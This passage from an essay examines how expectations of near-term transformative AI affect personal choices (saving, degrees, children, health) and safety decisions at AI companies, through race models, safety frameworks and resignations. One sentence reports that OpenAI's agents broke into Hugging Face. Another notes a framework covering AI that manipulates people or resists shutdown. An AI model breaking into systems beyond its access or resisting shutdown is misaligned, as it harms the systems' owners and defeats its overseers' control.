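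The answer depends heavily on what a saved dollar is worth after displacement. If it is worth three times as much as in an ordinary retirement, the total is $1 and the woman should save as much as she would if she didn't expect transformative AI. If displacement halved her spending, a saved dollar would be worth twice as much to her with a *θ* of 1, but eight times as much with a *θ* of 3. At eight times, the total is $2, so a cautious person has reason to save more than normal despite a 20% risk of extinction. However, this assumes that her savings keep their value, and inflation, new taxes or a collapse in share prices could make them worth much less.

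Denkenberger suggests that people who cut their saving should give much of the money to causes they care about, since they can still make a difference now. If they expect AI to turn out well, he sees little point in rushing through a bucket list, because travel and other pleasures should become cheaper later. One of the LessWrong members made a similar argument. This reasoning fails if AI causes extinction instead of abundance, so the woman in the example has some reason to take a long trip soon, particularly if she would enjoy it more at 35 than at 60.

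### Taking the money out early

AI could displace workers long before they retire, so they may need their savings early. Americans who withdraw money from a traditional 401(k) before they are 59½ usually pay income tax and a 10% penalty. An employer's contribution can more than cover that cost, so the account can be worthwhile even for someone with a short horizon.

Suppose a worker pays 22% tax on each extra dollar she earns, and her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she puts into her account. If she contributes $1,000, the account holds $1,500. If she later leaves the job and withdraws the money early, she loses 32% to tax and the early-withdrawal penalty and keeps $1,020. Had she taken the $1,000 as salary, she would have kept $780. Without the employer's contribution, the account would leave her with only $680. In this example, she does better with the account if the employer adds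 more than about 15 cents per dollar and she stays long enough to keep the employer's share.

A Roth IRA, which Americans fund with after-tax income, is more flexible. Savers can withdraw their contributions at any time without tax or a penalty, though different rules apply to investment gains. American law also protects most retirement savings from creditors in bankruptcy, which helps anyone who borrowed heavily because they expected a catastrophe soon.

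Most British savers cannot withdraw from a private pension before they are 55, and the limit rises to 57 in 2028. If Soares's odds are right, a 30-year-old has about a 15% chance of reaching 57. Someone who accepts those odds may reasonably prefer an account they can withdraw from sooner, unless their employer contributes a lot to the pension.

### Leaving a degree

A worker who stops paying into her pension can start again the next month, although she won't get back the contributions her employer would have made. Leaving university is harder to undo. In 2025, *Forbes* reported that a student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety, so she may have left as much to help reduce the danger as because she feared she had little time left.

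A first-year student can normally expect to use a four-year degree for about forty years. If she sees a 10% chance of extinction per decade, the expected figure falls to 31 years, and at 50% it falls to 10. At the higher risk, four years of study are a poor investment unless she enjoys them or the degree greatly improves her work. But a student with one year left would lose nearly 13 expected years of using the degree by dropping out, and save only one year of study, so she should usually finish even if she agrees with Soares.

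The calculation assumes that a degree keeps its value for as long as the world survives. Many people who build AI doubt this. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview about beliefs in Silicon Valley, said that almost every AI researcher asked what a normal 17-year-old should do had no idea, and feared there would be few jobs left. Some researchers wanted to build advanced AI partly to secure their own future, in case everyone else ended up in a "permanent underclass". They are in the race Maresca describes, but are competing through their careers as well as their savings.

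The economist Tyler Cowen says he works much harder because of AI, since the reward for extra work today has become so large. If he were 18 now, he says, he would feel he had to work hard to avoid falling behind. His advice suits someone who expects AI to change which skills are valuable, and it does not require staying at university. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who took part in Patel's podcast episode, also works all the time, but he said he would probably have been just as intense in any other pursuit. Observers could easily mistake such a person's ambition for an effect of short timelines.

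### Having children

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has written that he does not have a second child because he came to expect transformative AI much sooner. He thinks the decision should depend partly on whether a person works on reducing the danger and whether a child would seriously interfere with that work. Other parents on the forums where he wrote this have reached the opposite conclusion, including one who was expecting a second baby.

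If the risk of a fatal catastrophe is a constant 50% per decade, a newborn has about a 29% chance of reaching 18. At 10% per decade, the chance is 83%. Whether the lower figure is a reason not to have a child depends on whether a good but short childhood is worth having. A parent writing in *Raising children on the eve of AI* recalls that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether they should have a child despite the risk of nuclear war. The priest said yes, and the friend was born. The parent also worries about wrongly expecting something strange to happen soon and so failing to prepare children for a fairly normal future.

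Some people expect the first few years of parenthood to be exhausting and the later ones to be rewarding. If they also think the world will end in three years, they have one reason not to have a child, because they would go through the exhausting years and miss most of the rewarding ones. That reason mostly disappears if they expect to have fifteen years.

Forecasts can also change faster than people can revise their family plans. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecast for AI that could write code on its own from 2027 to the early 2030s, and expected superintelligence in 2034. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These are different milestones, but the outlook had shifted years later and then years earlier within about a year.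 People can adjust their saving to each new forecast, but a couple who put off having a child may find that they have waited too long, and parents cannot undo the decision to have one.

### Health and anxiety

A few forum members have changed how they look after their health. One 34-year-old stopped buying supplements meant to slow ageing, because they would take decades to make a noticeable difference. Another began eating slightly less carefully. A short time horizon should make people give up habits like these first, because the benefits are distant, although the supplements may never have worked.

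Hope about AI can instead encourage people to look after their health. Someone who thinks AI will cure most diseases in the 2030s has an unusually good reason to survive until then, and so to quit smoking now. One forum member who expected big changes within five years cared as much as ever about living longer, particularly in case progress slowed down.

Some people describe serious distress. One sought counselling after their expected date for transformative AI moved about twenty years closer within a few months. They compared it to a terminal diagnosis that few others would recognise, and said antidepressants had helped. Another had several months of worse insomnia before the fear faded to occasional flashes of dread. These people were answering a question about how short timelines had affected them, so people who felt unaffected had less reason to reply. Some also mentioned other problems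 in their lives at the time.

Others adjusted fairly quickly. One spent a few weeks in a daze after reading a pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky, then reasoned that dying in 20 years instead of 50 still felt far off. This person made medium-sized changes to their savings, career and health plans, and reported feeling "kind of okay about everything now".

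## What short timelines do to decisions inside AI companies

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of how short timelines affect the people who build AI. The evidence consists of essays, resignations, policy changes and anonymous interviews, mostly from 2026, along with some economic models and an experiment on volunteers. The people who build AI are at least a relevant group to study, because they face a possible catastrophe that everyone would share, with no known date, and also a chance of great wealth. But they also have rivals, investors and company shares, which could make them hurry whatever they believed about the future.

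### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

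Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* points, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra point of disaster risk if it wins, which has a chance of 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

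or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* set at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 1, and teams know their own capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners.

The model does not include time, but short timelines could still affect it. A company that expects the decisive system within a year has little time to gain ground through better research, so skipping tests becomes a more important way to get ahead, which is equivalent to a lower *μ*. Mistrust has much the same effect as enmity, because people who think a rival would be careless have more reason to win themselves.

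Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players did not choose clearly more safely when the risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. They were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to play unsafe when they were behind, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

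Those last two patterns need to be replicated, because they came from exploratory analysis after the researchers' preregistered predictions had failed. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that cautious people can behave recklessly in a race.

### How much of the hurry is impatience?

If people in AI companies expect the future to be short, they should also discount later profits more heavily. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can race ahead of safety research or pause until it catches up. In the model, companies that discount the future more heavily have more reason to race, just as impatient players have more reason to cheat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

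Impatience may explain only a little of the speed, however. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model of three companies as AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that racing companies would take 18 months to do this and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, based on a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In the model, if a common rule set how much computing power each company could devote to making AI more capable, they would take 69 months and run a 4.1% risk.

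At racing speed, another month's delay by all three companies would reduce the danger by about as much as removing a separate 8% risk of catastrophe. One company slowing alone would achieve only a third of that, about 2.8%. Gan assumes that companies discount later profits by 0.25% a month, so each would lose far more by hurrying than it gained by earning its profits sooner. Impatience alone could justify racing speed only if companies discounted the future by about 33% a year. If a company also feared a danger that its own speed could not affect, and added the researcher's 6.9% a year for it, its discount rate would still be only about 10% a year.

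In Gan's model, the rest comes from competition for commercial leadership, which accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. The share falls to 44% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%. Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed, so the model offers a possible explanation for that speed but doesn't measure the competitive pressure companies actually face.

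### The argument for staying in front

If someone will build dangerous AI anyway, a careful company may do more good by leading than by stopping. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his version of this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of those practices. He says the strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

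Suppose a careful company's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each of its two rivals' AIs would carry a 30% risk. If the careful company stays out of the race, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has a one in three chance of winning, the average risk falls to 23%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this multiplies each company's risk by more than about 1.29, joining makes the world less safe. The argument for joining therefore depends on how much the company speeds up the others and how much safer it really is, and its staff are poorly placed to judge either impartially.

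In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place. This is a strong objection to insisting on being first, though a company far behind would probably have less influence.

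Accounts of what Anthropic's staff believe also differ. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company was racing to get there first because it thought it was the only responsible laboratory. Amodei denies that the "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Both could be describing the company honestly, since employees may understand a strategy more crudely than its author intended.

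### Promises and research that pay off late

A short horizon should reduce the value of slow research, as it does the value of a professional reputation. For safety research, the deadline matters more than the discount rate. At a constant hazard rate of 6.9% a year, a five-year project has a 71% chance of finishing before the catastrophe. But if the decisive system will arrive within three years, the project has almost no chance of helping to make that system safe.

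A company's safety framework sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, so changes to these frameworks can show whether long-term promises weaken. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

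In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The new version of the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone.

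Both companies thus pointed to rivals. Neither said that a promise mattered less because there would be little time for anyone to hold them to it, though a company would be unlikely to say so. Other revisions broadened frameworks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover AI that manipulates people or resists attempts to shut it down.

Later events also show that believing time is short can come before a stronger commitment as well as a weaker one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He responded with a new promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and by November Anthropic had begun working with them.

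### Faster cures and the risk people would accept

Someone who expects to die of cancer within a few years may accept a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for a cure. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, that he survived an early cancer, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He has a personal reason to hurry, but he is asking for AI development to slow down.

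His position makes sense even for someone who cares only about their own survival. Suppose that AI would cure every fatal illness as soon as it arrived safely, that building it now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting a year would halve this. A person who has a chance *m* of dying during that year should wait if

(1 − *m*) × 0.95 > 0.90

which is true if *m* is below 5.3%. Americans reach that yearly risk of death at about 80, so nearly everyone making decisions in an AI company should prefer to wait. If a year's delay lowered the risk only from 10% to 9.5%, people older than their early fifties would do better to go ahead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A colleague of the same age who thought it would achieve little could reasonably want to hurry.

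About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. Someone who cared equally about everyone alive, but ignored later generations, should therefore wait a year if that lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and argues that even a high risk of catastrophe may be acceptable to people now living. He often favours moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Unlike surgical patients, however, most of the people an AI company puts at risk have not been asked for their consent.

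People would probably accept less risk for money than for a longer life. Suppose a woman values a year of life at six times what she spends in it, and AI will either kill her or permanently raise her spending. The largest risk she should accept depends on *θ*, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her:

| Increase in spending | *θ* = 1 | *θ* = 2 | *θ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
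| A hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 8% |

If *θ* is above 1, money can improve her life only up to a limit, so she would not accept much more risk to become a hundred times richer than to become ten times richer. An extra decade of life need not lose its value in this way. If AI would double her remaining years without changing her spending, she should accept a risk of up to 50%, whatever *θ* is.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might do without transformative AI if some risk remained. Charles Jones (2024) had shown that a planner might accept a large risk if wealth could improve life without limit, and Growiec and Prettner agree that this assumption can reverse their result.

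The value of *θ* matters even when there is a limit. At 1.25, the figure Freeman and Groom recommended to the UK Treasury, the woman in the example would accept a 31% risk for a hundredfold increase. So economics does not show that every reasonable person would refuse the gamble, but it does suggest that people who expect huge benefits should still want to spend heavily on reducing the risk.

### Staying, resigning and warning

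In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that its head, Sam Altman, had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down.

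Coxon decided that such statements were not enough. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

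Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

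Someone who puts the risk at 10% a decade has little reason to change a pension plan but could be justified in devoting a career to reducing that risk. That person can't decide whether to stay at an AI company from the estimate alone. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them safer, so both men could have made the right choice. Hubinger's case for staying is weaker if his presence mainly reassures people who would otherwise demand that the company slow down.

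David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people followed this advice, companies would lose skilled researchers and some public trust, but they might also lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision. One departure may change little if a less worried person takes the job.

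Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, warned in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

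By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

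Those sources are not a random sample, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Even so, their fears suggest that not everyone who expects a catastrophe becomes resigned to it. For some, the higher stakes mattered more than the shorter future. Rotblat faced a similar choice on the Manhattan Project, though he believed the race was over.

### Revenue, shares and China

Companies might hurry just as much if nobody in them feared extinction. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Amodei called the money "the trap" because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company may gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. That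 is a reason to examine his proposal closely, but it cannot show that he is insincere, because he would have the same commercial interest if his fears were justified.

Shares could also keep worried employees quiet. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Money did not stop him, but his case is weak evidence about the thousands who stayed. If shares do hold people back, resignations and public warnings should cluster just after employees receive them, which researchers could check with employment records.

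National rivalry gives companies another reason to hurry and governments a reason to let them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, which people could use to justify pressing on.

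Coxon, who worked at both companies, said OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were locked in a race, according to Fortune (2026). If that is accurate, two groups with different beliefs were racing in much the same way, which suggests that companies can rush without fearing catastrophe. That fear could still make a company move faster than it otherwise would. Coxon also had only four months to observe Anthropic.

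A speed limit on every company would be a much better test. People who hurry only because their rivals do should welcome it. Those who want cures before they or their relatives die would still have a reason to resist, as would investors who want their returns sooner. Without such a limit, researchers could compare how companies respond to different kinds of news. If beliefs about timelines matter, companies should change their testing and release plans after forecasts change, even in months when no rival releases anything. Researchers would have to account for technical progress, which can change both the forecasts and the plans.

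### Safeguards and their problems

Companies can make commitments before the pressure comes, such as naming test results that would make them stop. This helps if people judge more calmly in advance than when a rival is about to overtake them. But a company can rewrite its own rules when they become burdensome, as Anthropic's dropped promise shows. Requiring an outside body's consent, or several months' public notice, would make that harder.

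Making a rule harder to change also makes it harder to correct. Kaplan's argument for dropping the pause could be right if stopping would only give the lead to a more careless developer. To avoid that, a company could promise to slow down only if its main rivals do the same. Gan finds that one company slowing down alone improves safety much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. But a conditional promise has no effect until others join, and every company can wait for the others to join first.

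Such agreements need outside verification, because otherwise each company would have to trust its competitors' word. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and does not limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. In Gan's model, making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, a much smaller reduction than the common rule achieves.

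Verification could also make a race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that learns a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh, as Gan describes their work, find instead that companies have more difficulty pacing themselves when they can hide their capabilities. The results differ partly because teams in the first model choose their safety level once, while companies in the second can respond to each other over time. Evaluators could reduce the danger by confirming that a company has followed the rules without publishing how capable its models are. They would still need to be independent, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

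Amodei now wants legislation that includes speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies could be illegal without government support. A national law would not bind foreign companies, as Bessent's objection implies. Amodei's answer is to seek an agreement with China while still restricting its access to advanced chips, though the restrictions may make an agreement harder to reach.

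The case for protecting dissent is that employees may be the first to notice when a company breaks its promises. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns publicly, according to The Hill. Six of them stayed anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list of signatories to the July 2026 statement, in which 267 of the 1,134 are anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity rather than punishment, but the number is high for a statement that several of their own executives had signed.

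Protecting people who speak to the public could also encourage mistaken leaks, given the unilateralist's curse. A confidential route to a regulator with technical staff would let someone check the claim before rivals learned anything from it. That would not help an employee who cannot afford to leave. Companies could let people who resign over safety keep shares they were about to receive, but anyone planning to leave could then claim to be worried about safety. Handing out shares in small amounts every month from the start would avoid the need to judge motives, and an employee in Coxon's position would have had much less to lose by resigning in September instead of November.
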